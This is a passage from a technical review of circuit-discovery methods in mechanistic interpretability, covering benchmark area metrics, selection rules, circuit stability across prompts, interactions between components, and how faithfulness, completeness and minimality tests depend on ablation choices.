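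Even the choice of best method overall depends on how one combines the tasks. Conmy and colleagues judged ACDC the best of three methods because it had the largest area on three tasks. In their course notes *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Atkinson and Prakash (2024) instead emphasise its area across all tasks, which was 0.596, compared with 0.692 for a method that learns which parts of the model to keep.

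Most behaviours have no reference circuit. For these, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, propose areas based on faithfulness. Let $f(k)$ be the share of the full model's logit difference that a circuit with a proportion $k$ of the edges recovers. The two measures are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\, dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\, dk .$$

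CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, rewards circuits that perform the task well. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, penalises any departure from the full model, so 0 is best. CPR can exceed 1 because circuits that leave out the opposing components can outperform the model. Mueller and colleagues measure $f$ at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and join the points with straight lines. They chose to use areas as metrics so that the threshold would not affect comparisons between methods.

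This makes the measures fair to methods but not very informative about small circuits. Half of the area lies between 50% and 100% of the edges, and less than 1% lies below a size of 1%. The hand-traced name-completion circuit has about 3% of the edges, and ACDC's greater-than circuit has 0.2%. Consider two methods:

- One recovers nothing at any measured size up to 1% of the edges and is perfect from 2% upwards. Its CMD is 0.014.
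- The other is perfect at every size except 50%, where it is off by 5%. Its CMD is 0.020.

The first method has the better score, but only the second could supply a circuit of 300 edges in GPT-2 Small. Leading methods often score between 0.01 and 0.04 on name completion, so a difference of 0.01 is weak evidence of which method finds the better small circuit. Someone publishing a single circuit needs the value of $f$ at that circuit's size and at neighbouring sizes, preferably on prompts not used to choose the size.

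### Changing only the selection

A competition based on the benchmark tested how much a better selection rule can achieve. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report three entries on finding circuits. Brunello and colleagues scored paths, and another team combined the scores of several methods. Only Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, concentrated on selection, starting from EAP-IG scores. (Arad and Belinkov were both organisers and members of this team.)

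The benchmark's usual selection method is greedy. It starts at the output, works backwards by adding the highest-ranked edges that connect to what it has already selected, and prunes anything left disconnected. Nikankin and colleagues tried three changes:

- **Filtering by sign.** They recomputed the scores on ten resampled sets of prompts and discarded edges whose average score was not clearly positive or negative. In two of the cases they examined, 9.1% and 6.5% of edges changed sign between samples.
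- **A minimum share of positive edges.** They reserved part of the circuit for the edges with the largest positive scores and filled the rest by absolute value, as in the last row of the four-component example.
- **Integer programming.** They replaced the greedy search with an optimiser that finds the connected circuit of at most $k$ edges with the highest total score.

The sign filter is less strict than it appears. It keeps an edge if the interval $\mu \pm 1.96\,\sigma/\sqrt{10}$ excludes values near zero, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the edge's scores across ten resamples. But $\sigma$ already estimates the score's uncertainty, so dividing by $\sqrt{10}$ makes the interval about three times too narrow. For example, an edge with a mean of 0.010 and a standard deviation of 0.010 passes a test against zero, although a proper 95% interval would run from about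 −0.010 to 0.030.

On the public test sets, the team compared its preferred combinations with greedy selection:

| Model and task | CMD, greedy → new (lower is better) | CPR, greedy → new (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, name completion | 0.031 → 0.029 | 2.49 → 2.51 |
| Qwen-2.5, name completion | 0.037 → 0.037 | 2.27 → 2.51 |
| Gemma-2, name completion | 0.066 → 0.076 | 5.62 → 5.45 |
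| Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | 0.185 → 0.182 | 1.06 → 1.09 |
| Gemma-2, multiple choice | 0.088 → 0.091 | 1.88 → 1.91 |
| Gemma-2, science questions | 0.046 → 0.045 | 1.91 → 1.89 |

Eight of the twelve results improved (one by too little to show after rounding), but only one by more than 5%. For CMD, the new combination was integer programming with a minimum share of positive edges. On the validation data, adding the minimum share to integer programming made a difference in only two of the six cases, name completion and multiple choice in Gemma-2. Those are also the two cases where CMD got worse on the test data.

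On the competition's private test data, the version with all three changes had a better CMD score than the EAP-IG baseline in three of nine cases, tied in three and did worse in three. The largest loss was on multiple choice in Llama-3.1, where its CMD was 0.45 and the baseline's was 0.14. Arad and colleagues still call the entry's CMD scores especially strong. Its CPR was better than the baseline's in seven of the nine cases.

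Integer programming was much better than the greedy method at maximising the total score, but this hardly improved faithfulness. Nikankin and colleagues take this as a sign that the scores differ from the edges' true importance. Another possible reason is that the effects of changing single edges don't sum to the effect of changing many at once, in which case even exact scores would have the same problem.

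### How membership changes near the boundary

The gap at the cut-off also determines how much a circuit depends on the particular prompts. Suppose that, in the six-component example, the choice of prompts gives each average effect a standard error of 0.03. Components 3 and 4, at 0.60 and 0.30, would practically never swap places, so the top three would be the same in almost every sample. Components 4 and 5, at 0.30 and 0.28, would swap in about a third of samples, and each swap would change which components are in the top four.

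*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measured this kind of variation for EAP-IG in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The tasks were name completion, greater-than and subject–verb agreement. The paper compared circuits by their Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. For example, if two four-edge circuits have three edges in common, they contain five distinct edges in total, so their index is 3/5, or 0.6.

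| What changed | Average Jaccard index | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts resampled from the same set | 0.561 | 0.44 |
| New prompts from the same source | 0.790 | 0.30 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.15 |

Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's prediction differs from the full model's. Two circuits of equal size with a Jaccard index of 0.561 share about 72% of their edges. Resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than drawing new ones did, which is odd because the two should produce similar variation if the sets are equally large. The sets may have differed in size. The figures for paraphrasing leave out subject–verb agreement.

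Some of the variation across prompts would remain even with perfect estimates. When Méloux and colleagues measured exact edge effects in GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. For plain edge attribution patching, it often exceeded the mean. At those ratios, averaging the estimates takes at least four times as many prompts to be as precise as averaging the exact effects. More prompts would not remove a consistent error in the gradient.

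The researchers tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. This standard is stricter for small circuits. Two circuits of 100 edges can differ in 11 edges and still reach 0.8, while two circuits of four edges fall below it if they differ in one. The researchers also acknowledge that a low index could come from a few borderline edges around a stable core. Reporting how often each edge appears across the resamples would show whether this is the case. In the six-component example, components 1 to 3 would appear in nearly every top four, component 4 in about two-thirds and component 5 in about one-third.

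Changing the method's settings can alter a circuit more than resampling the prompts does. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, two EAP-IG circuits for the greater-than task, with 10 and 28 edges, shared only three edges (a Jaccard index of 0.086). They were found with different ways of patching and of combining scores over prompts. Their circuit errors were almost the same, at 0.20 and 0.19, so comparing their performance would not have shown which to prefer. For name completion, two versions of the method produced circuits of 6 and 9 edges that shared one edge, but both circuits disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so neither was a good account of the behaviour. Resampling the prompts under one group of settings would not reveal these differences between circuits.

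## From errors in single components to claims about a circuit

Méloux and colleagues compared two greater-than circuits that shared only three edges but matched the full model about equally well. A claim about a circuit concerns the effect of patching many components at once, whereas attribution patching estimates the effect of patching each one alone. How much errors in these estimates undermine the claim depends on how the individual effects combine.

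### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues, who traced the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 Small by hand, proposed that a circuit should be faithful, complete and minimal. All three are claims about joint interventions. Here $C$ is the circuit, $\bar{C}$ is everything outside it, and $\Delta_S$ is the exact effect of patching every component in a set $S$ at once.

A circuit is faithful if patching everything outside it hardly changes the metric. As a score,

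$$f(C) = 1 - \frac{\Delta_{\bar{C}}}{\Delta_{\text{all}}} ,$$

where $\Delta_{\text{all}}$ is the effect of patching the whole model. A perfect circuit scores 1, and a circuit that does no better than the fully patched model scores 0.

A circuit is complete if it leaves out nothing that the model uses for the behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, test this by patching the circuit itself and leaving the rest of the model intact:

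$$g(C) = 1 - \frac{\Delta_C}{\Delta_{\text{all}}} .$$

This score should be 0, because the rest of the model should not be able to do the task. Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 in the full model and 0 when everything is patched. If it is 2.7 with only the circuit intact and 0.6 with only the rest intact, then $f$ is 0.9 and $g$ is 0.2.

A circuit is minimal if it needs every one of its members. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), a study of transformers that fit formulas to data, uses a typical test of minimality. With everything outside the circuit already patched, patching any one member as well must lower performance by at least a set amount. However, the test measures this drop from the full model's performance, not the intact circuit's. If a circuit keeps 90% of the full model's performance and the required drop is 5%, a useless member passes, because performance without it is still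 10% below the full model's. Measuring the drop from the intact circuit's performance would avoid this.

Researchers report faithfulness far more often than completeness or minimality, partly because it takes less computation. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) point out in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* that faithfulness is a single measurement, while completeness and minimality, as Wang and colleagues defined them, require a search over many possible circuits.

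### If the effects add up

Suppose that the effect of patching a set is the sum of its members' single effects. The error in a circuit's estimated effect is then the sum of its members' errors:

$$\sum_{i \in C} \Delta_i - \sum_{i \in C} \hat{\Delta}_i = \sum_{i \in C} (\Delta_i - \hat{\Delta}_i) .$$

If 100 components each have an error of 0.01 and all the errors share a sign, they sum to 1.00. If the errors are independent, with a typical size of 0.01 and an average of zero, they mostly cancel and the sum is typically about 0.10. A slight tendency to agree is enough to lose much of this benefit. With $n$ errors of standard deviation $s$ and an average correlation $\rho$ between them, the standard deviation of the sum is

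$$s\sqrt{n\,\bigl(1 + (n-1)\rho\bigr)} ,$$

which is 0.33 for 100 errors of 0.01 with a correlation of only 0.1. Errors on a single prompt often do share a sign, as the work on GUIDED-AP found.

Predicting faithfulness is harder than predicting the circuit's own effect, because so many components are outside the circuit. A circuit of 1,000 edges in GPT-2 Small leaves out 31,491 edges. An error of 0.0001 in each would be too small to notice in any ranking, but if the errors share a sign they sum to 3.1, about as much as the whole logit difference in the example above. If they are independent, the sum is only about 0.02. Verification doesn't correct these errors, because it measures only the highest-ranked components. The scores also have to keep their signs, because scores that average absolute values over prompts cannot be added up to give the effect of a set, even if every estimate is perfect.

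Additivity would also make the completeness test redundant. The effects of the circuit and of the rest would sum to $\Delta_{\text{all}}$, so $g$ would always equal $1 - f$, and any faithful circuit would score well on completeness. The two tests give separate information only because effects interact.

### Redundant heads and other interactions

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, write the joint effect without assuming additivity. In the notation used here,

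$$\Delta_S = \sum_{i \in S} \Delta_i + \sum_{\substack{T \subseteq S \\ |T| \ge 2}} \sigma_T .$$

For a pair, $\sigma_{ij} = \Delta_{ij} - \Delta_i - \Delta_j$ is the part of the joint effect that the two single effects don't account for. The term for a larger group is what remains of its joint effect after subtracting the single effects and the terms for the smaller groups within it. The table shows three ways two heads could combine to produce a joint effect of −1.

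| How the heads combine | Patch A | Patch B | Patch both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each adds its own half | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Either head is enough | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Both heads are needed | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

When either head alone is enough for the behaviour, both exact effects are 0. An estimator that ranks and sizes effects perfectly scores both heads 0 and ranks them last, with the components that do nothing. Top-k recall is perfect, the mean absolute error is zero, and verification confirms both scores. If the researcher leaves both heads out of the circuit, the faithfulness test patches them together and the behaviour disappears. The researcher then knows that the circuit is missing something, but can't tell from the scores which components to add.

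When both heads are needed, the single effects sum to −2, twice the joint effect. The same happens when one head only passes information to another, because patching either breaks the same route. Circuits consist largely of such routes, so adding the total effects of their members tends to count the same loss several times.

The name-completion circuit contains real redundancy. Its backup name movers have small exact effects because they take over only when the main name movers fail. Vaidvanathan and colleagues note that Wang and colleagues found these heads by knocking out combinations of heads they already suspected of doing the same job. A search that relies on such prior hypotheses doesn't scale to large models.

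Small interactions can together matter as much as large ones because there are so many of them. A set of 100 components has 4,950 pairs, and an average interaction of 0.0002 per pair adds up to 0.99. In GPT-2 Small, patching all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, less than the roughly 4.7 from patching only the 26 heads of the name-completion circuit. Vaidvanathan and colleagues present this as an interaction. But the two numbers would also fit additive effects if patching the other 118 heads raised the logit difference by about 1.0. Patching those 118 heads by themselves would help distinguish the two explanations.

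A cheaper diagnostic comes from measuring each component in both patching directions. Let $Y(x, y)$ be the metric when the component's activation comes from prompt $x$ and everything that bypasses it comes from prompt $y$, with $c$ for clean and $k$ for corrupted. The drop under noising minus the gain under denoising is

$$\bigl[Y(c,c) - Y(k,c)\bigr] - \bigl[Y(c,k) - Y(k,k)\bigr] ,$$

which measures how much the component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. For one of two redundant heads the difference is $0 - 1 = -1$. For one of two heads that are both needed, it is $1 - 0 = +1$. Ranking by denoising alone isn't a solution, because it gives scores near zero to heads that matter only when others are active. In GPT-2's name-completion circuit, these include the heads that detect repeated names.

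Vaidvanathan and colleagues used exact patching to compare the two rankings of heads. In GPT-2 Small, the Spearman correlation was 0.996 for subject–verb agreement, where the clean and corrupted prompts differ by one word's ending. For name completion, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompts swapped the two names, but 0.509 when they used three unrelated names. In GPT-2 Medium, it fell as low as 0.15. Closely matched prompts therefore keep interactions small and also make linear estimates more accurate. Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on small transformers compiled from written programs, whose true circuits they know. The problem is hard to see on these benchmarks, because in 99 of 129 such programs every interaction of this kind was practically zero.

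The redundant pair also suggests why EAP-IG can find better circuits without estimating single effects better. Suppose the metric is $x + y - xy$ and both activations fall from 1 to 0. Patching either one alone changes nothing, but patching both lowers the metric from 1 to 0. Attribution patching gives each activation a score of 0, which is its correct single effect. EAP-IG moves both activations together, so the slope with respect to $x$, which is $1 - y$, averages 0.5 along the path. With many steps, each activation scores −0.5, and the two scores sum to the joint effect of −1. EAP-IG also gives each activation −0.5 in the earlier $xy$ example, where the scores again sum to the joint effect. These scores are sensible as shares of a joint effect, even though they are badly wrong as estimates of single effects.

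### Zhang and Wang's bound for selective correction

Zhang and Wang prove a bound on the total error of their workflow, in which a researcher computes the reliability score $\tilde{R}_i$ for every component and applies the second-order correction $c_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\delta_i^{\top} H_{ii}\,\delta_i$ only where the score is at least $\tau$. Let $\hat{\Delta}_{\text{sel}}$ be the sum of all the estimates plus these corrections. Then

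$$\left|\sum_i \Delta_i - \hat{\Delta}_{\text{sel}}\right| \le \tau \sum_{\tilde{R}_i < \tau} |\hat{\Delta}_i| + \frac{1}{6}\sum_i L_i \lVert\delta_i\rVert^3 .$$

The first term covers the corrections the researcher skipped. A reliability score below $\tau$ means the skipped correction is smaller than $\tau$ times the estimate, so if $\tau$ is 0.1 and the unflagged estimates have a total size of 3.0, this term is 0.30. The second term covers the cubic remainders of all components, flagged or not, and depends on the unknown constants $L_i$.

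The bound assumes the worst case, in which all the errors share a sign. Zhang and Wang also give a tighter version that accounts for how much the skipped corrections cancel. But there is little reason to skip them. Since $\tilde{R}_i = |c_i| / |\hat{\Delta}_i|$, a researcher who has computed the score already has the one-step correction $c_i$. Adding it to every estimate removes the first term of the bound.

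Even a perfect bound of this kind would not limit the error in a circuit's effect. Every $\Delta_i$ in it comes from patching one component alone. In the redundant pair, each estimate is 0, each correction is 0 and each remainder is 0, so the error bound is 0. It is also correct, because the single effects do sum to 0. The joint effect is −1, and all of it comes from the cross term between the two heads,

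$$\delta_x H_{xy}\, \delta_y = (-1)(-1)(-1) = -1 ,$$

which the corrections leave out.

Zhang and Wang state that the bound applies to components patched independently, and that joint patching adds these cross terms. They argue that independent patching matches standard practice, since circuit-finding tools use rankings of single components, and that cross terms affect the total for a circuit but not the ranking. This argument is correct if the goal is to reproduce the exact ranking, but it doesn't help a researcher who wants to use the ranking to build a faithful circuit. Zhang and Wang also acknowledge that their correction does not address completeness or minimality.

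### Overlap with a reference circuit

If individual scores don't determine a circuit's effect, its resemblance to a known circuit may not either. Hanna and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 Small. They used scores from plain edge attribution patching, EAP-IG and exact patching to build circuits of 30 to 1,000 edges, or up to 2,000 where necessary. They then patched every edge outside the circuit and measured faithfulness. They were looking for a circuit that contained 1–2% of the edges and recovered at least 85% of the model's performance.

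| Task | Example | Faithfulness of the circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Name completion | The recipient of a gift | Exact scores soon exceed 0.8, both approximations level off at 0.6 |
| Gender bias | "She" or "he" after a profession | Exact scores do better up to 500 edges, both approximations exceed 0.8 |
| Greater-than | A later year | EAP-IG is about 0.1 above the plain method for small circuits |
| Capital–country | The country for "Tirana" | EAP-IG is at least 0.2 above the plain method at every size |
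| Subject–verb agreement | "Are" after "The keys on the cabinet" | The plain method's circuits fail completely until 1,000 edges |
| Hypernymy | "Gems" for "diamonds" | At 2,000 edges, EAP-IG with KL divergence is fully faithful, the plain method only halfway |

The failure on subject–verb agreement shows how much missing one component can harm a circuit. Plain edge attribution patching did not give a high score to the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP layer, which is essential for a faithful circuit on this task, although the other methods did. It also selected many heads without any incoming edge. The procedure then pruned these heads, which left the circuits of 100 and 200 edges empty.

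Exact scores didn't always produce the best circuit. On hypernymy, neither of the two circuits built from them matched the one built using EAP-IG with KL divergence. Approximation error can't explain this, because exact scores have none. The result would be expected if the effects of single components are an imperfect guide to their joint effects. Hanna and colleagues suggest that the EAP-IG circuit may also perform well because it leaves out important components that work against the right answer.

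To study overlap, they added three related tasks, bringing the total to nine. For each task, they took the smallest circuit with at least 85% faithfulness and ran it on every other task. They measured the overlap between each pair of circuits with the Jaccard index. Across pairs, faithfulness on the other task had a correlation of 0.86 with node overlap and 0.83 with edge overlap.

These correlations depend heavily on the extremes, where circuits with almost nothing in common fail on each other's tasks and nearly identical ones succeed. Between the extremes, overlap is a poor substitute for faithfulness. The capital–country and hypernymy circuits have a node overlap of 0.58. The hypernymy circuit reaches a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capital–country task, but the capital–country circuit reaches only 0.2 on the hypernymy task. The circuits for two variants of the greater-than task have a similar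 overlap, 0.64, and each does well on the other's task. Because overlap is the same in both directions and faithfulness isn't, no formula based on overlap alone could predict both results for the first pair.

This test compares circuits for different tasks rather than an approximate circuit and a reference circuit for the same task. For the second kind of comparison, Hanna and colleagues point to their main results, where plain edge attribution patching found circuits that shared most of their nodes with hand-traced ones but were not always faithful. Which components two circuits share matters more for faithfulness than how many they share, and leaving out an important edge, such as the one from the input to the first MLP layer, barely changes the overlap.

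*Failure by Interference* (2025), a later study of why language models make mistakes with balanced parentheses, first tried approximations such as edge attribution patching, but here too the circuits were not reasonably faithful. It switched to exact patching and required an average faithfulness of 0.9. The test of approximations was preliminary and its scores were not published, so it is weak evidence about how often the approximation fails.

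### What the test puts in place of the missing parts

A faithfulness score also depends on what the researcher substitutes for everything outside the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that define such a test:

- how finely to divide the model, for example into heads or neurons
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths
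- which value to insert
- whether to ablate at all token positions or only at some
- whether to destroy the signal in a clean run or restore it in a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

In a comparison of seven well-known studies, no two made all six choices the same way. One choice is the inserted value, which may be zero, random noise, the activation from a corrupted prompt (resampling) or the average activation over many prompts (mean ablation). Resampling and mean ablation remove only information that varies between prompts, while zero ablation also removes whatever stays constant. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* illustrates this with a group of components outside the circuit whose output is the same nonzero value on every prompt of the task. Replacing that output with zero is likely to make the circuit look very unfaithful, while resampling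 inserts the value that was already there and gives a very good score.

Ablating nodes is a more lenient test than ablating edges. If two heads belong to the circuit but the connection between them doesn't, ablating the nodes outside the circuit leaves that connection working. The name-completion circuit is a set of edges, but Wang and colleagues tested it by ablating nodes. The direction of patching also affects how strict the test is. If the researcher inserts the circuit's clean activations into a corrupted run, the clean signal can spread through edges that the circuit excludes. Inserting corrupted activations everywhere outside the circuit in a clean run blocks those routes.

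*Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, a post on the same work, describes how much this changed the docstring circuit's score. Ablating edges gave a very different result from ablating nodes. Restricting the circuit's edges to their specified token positions greatly reduced faithfulness, while switching from resampling to mean ablation greatly raised the edge-level circuit's score. One possible reason for the increase is that a resampled activation carries details of another prompt, which can actively favour a wrong answer, while averaging blurs those details.

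Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly determines the task a circuit has to perform. To pass with mean ablation, a circuit has to supply what distinguishes one prompt from the average prompt, while zero ablation requires it to supply everything. The scores that select the circuit also depend on the ablation. Attribution patching with matched prompts estimates the effect of resampling from the corrupted prompt. If the researcher then tests the circuit with mean ablation, a poor result may come from the change of intervention and not from errors in the estimates. Using the average activation as $a_i'$ when computing the scores would remove this mismatch.

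A good average can also hide failures on particular prompts. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) searched for inputs on which published circuits differ most from the full model. The name-completion and docstring circuits behaved differently from the model even on some ordinary prompts from their own tasks.

### Circuits of neurons and circuits of larger parts

The unit of analysis affects both how small a faithful circuit can be and what the circuit means. Arora and colleagues looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B on four kinds of subject–verb agreement. They scored units on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the highest-scoring ones, and used mean ablation to test faithfulness and completeness on 40 new pairs. When they used integrated gradients, circuits of individual neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates. The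 MLP's output mixes the neurons' activations, so one active neuron affects many output coordinates.

Replacing integrated gradients with RelP made the circuits smaller still. About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and RelP needed one backward pass, while the version of integrated gradients it replaced used ten. RelP treats attention weights, the scale of the normalisation and part of the activation function as constants, and it halves the gradient wherever two non-constant quantities are multiplied. These rules keep the total score the same from layer to layer.

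In the $xy$ example, halving the gradient gives each activation −0.5, as EAP-IG does. This is the activation's share of the joint effect, not its exact effect. RelP's success is therefore evidence that it selects good sets of neurons for this task, but not that its scores are accurate effect sizes. Integrated gradients in this experiment followed each neuron's own path, which approximates the exact single effect, yet it produced worse circuits than RelP. However, subject–verb agreement is a simple task with closely matched prompts, so mean ablation leaves much of the sentence's processing in place.

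Measuring a circuit's faithfulness and completeness gives little information about whether it is particular to its task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani tested two further properties on five models and six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, name completion and science questions. A circuit is consistent if the same units recur across examples, and specific if ablating it harms performance on its own task more than on other tasks. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the top 10% of units by EAP-IG or RelP. The task's circuit consisted of the units that appeared in at least half of these selections. They set the circuit's activations to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples.

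| Median reuse and average specificity | EAP-IG | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers: share of each example's circuit in the task circuit | 88.6% | 78.4% |
| Neurons: share of each example's circuit in the task circuit | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Heads and MLP layers: extra accuracy lost on the circuit's own task | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Neurons: extra accuracy lost on the circuit's own task | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

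Circuits of heads and MLP layers were consistent but hardly specific, since ablating another task's circuit did almost as much harm as ablating the task's own. Circuits of neurons were specific, but few neurons recurred across examples. Features from sparse autoencoders in Gemma-2-2B behaved much like neurons. The conclusions also held with mean ablation, which was worth checking because zero ablation can damage a model in ways unrelated to the task.

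Some of the overlap between the larger circuits would occur whatever the tasks were, because there are few MLP layers to choose from. The EAP-IG circuits in the two Gemma models consisted almost entirely of MLP layers. Gemma-2-2B has 234 heads and MLP layers, so the top 10% is about 23 components. Only 26 of the 234 are MLP layers, and any two selections of 23 from 26 share at least 20.

The two scoring methods also disagreed. Their scores for the same example had an average Spearman correlation of 0.36, and their circuits of heads and MLP layers for the same task had a Jaccard index of 0.23. Two EAP-IG circuits for different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, so changing the method changed the circuit more than changing the task did. Li and Subramani didn't compare either method with exact effects, so we can't tell from the disagreement which one is less accurate, but at most one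 of two such different rankings can be close to the exact one.

### Does a faithfulness test make accurate scores unnecessary?

Errors in the scores arguably no longer matter once the circuit has passed a faithfulness test, because the scores are used only to select a set of components. The joint intervention then measures the effect of the whole set, including all interactions, with one forward pass per prompt instead of a sum of estimates. *MechRL* (2026) takes this idea further by training a policy to remove edges from GPT-2 Small one at a time, with faithfulness under joint patching as the reward. However, its search starts from a prefiltered graph, so it can't restore an edge that the filter wrongly removed.

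The reply holds for the claim that the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour on these prompts under this kind of ablation, but not for claims about which components the model uses. Suppose a model has two redundant heads, A and B, and an idle head, C, and the metric is 1 as long as A or B works.

| Circuit | Faithfulness $f$ | Completeness score $g$ (ideal 0) | Members whose removal breaks the circuit |
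|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | A |
| A and B | 1 | 0 | None |
| A and C | 1 | 1 | A |
| A, B and C | 1 | 0 | None |

All four circuits are perfectly faithful. The first omits a redundant head, and the completeness test reveals this because B still does the task when A is patched. The third includes a needless head, and a minimality test that removes one head at a time reveals that. But that test also marks both heads in the second circuit, the correct one, as needless, since removing either makes no difference. Only removing A and B together shows that B matters and C doesn't. Redundancy is why testing minimality and completeness requires a search over sets of components.

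Opposing components cause a different failure. Suppose a circuit's three members contribute +3, +1 and −1, the full model's metric is 3, and a circuit counts as faithful if it is within 0.5 of that. The whole circuit gives 3. Removing them one at a time gives 0, 2 and 4, so every member seems necessary, yet the first one alone also gives 3. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, identify monotonicity as the property that rules this out. A faithfulness test is monotonic if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. With such a test, if removing any single member makes the circuit unfaithful, no smaller part can be faithful either, because adding members back to that part would eventually give the circuit with just one member removed, which would then have to be faithful. They prove monotonicity under strong conditions, which include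 testing the circuit against every combination of the patched values.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) gives an example in which some of these claims hold and others do not. With 79 heads, the circuit alone kept about 60% of the model's margin for the right label, far more than a random set of similar size. With 189 heads, it did better than the intact model under both resampling and mean ablation. The researchers say the circuit is complete within the layers they studied but not minimal. The larger circuit probably leaves out heads that reduce the margin, so it is a better explanation of how the model can produce the right label than of how strongly the model prefers it.

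Faithfulness tests are least informative about the sizes of individual effects, because they use only the list of the circuit's members. In the earlier example, estimators P and Q select the same top three components, so their circuits are equally faithful even though P's scores are twice the exact effects. No test of the circuit as a whole would expose this error. Measuring each member's exact effect would expose it, but when components interact, even an exact effect depends on which other components are intact. For example, patching head A changes nothing in the full model but destroys the behaviour in the faithful circuit that contains only A. A claim that A contributes 0% or 100% of the effect is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which other components were intact.
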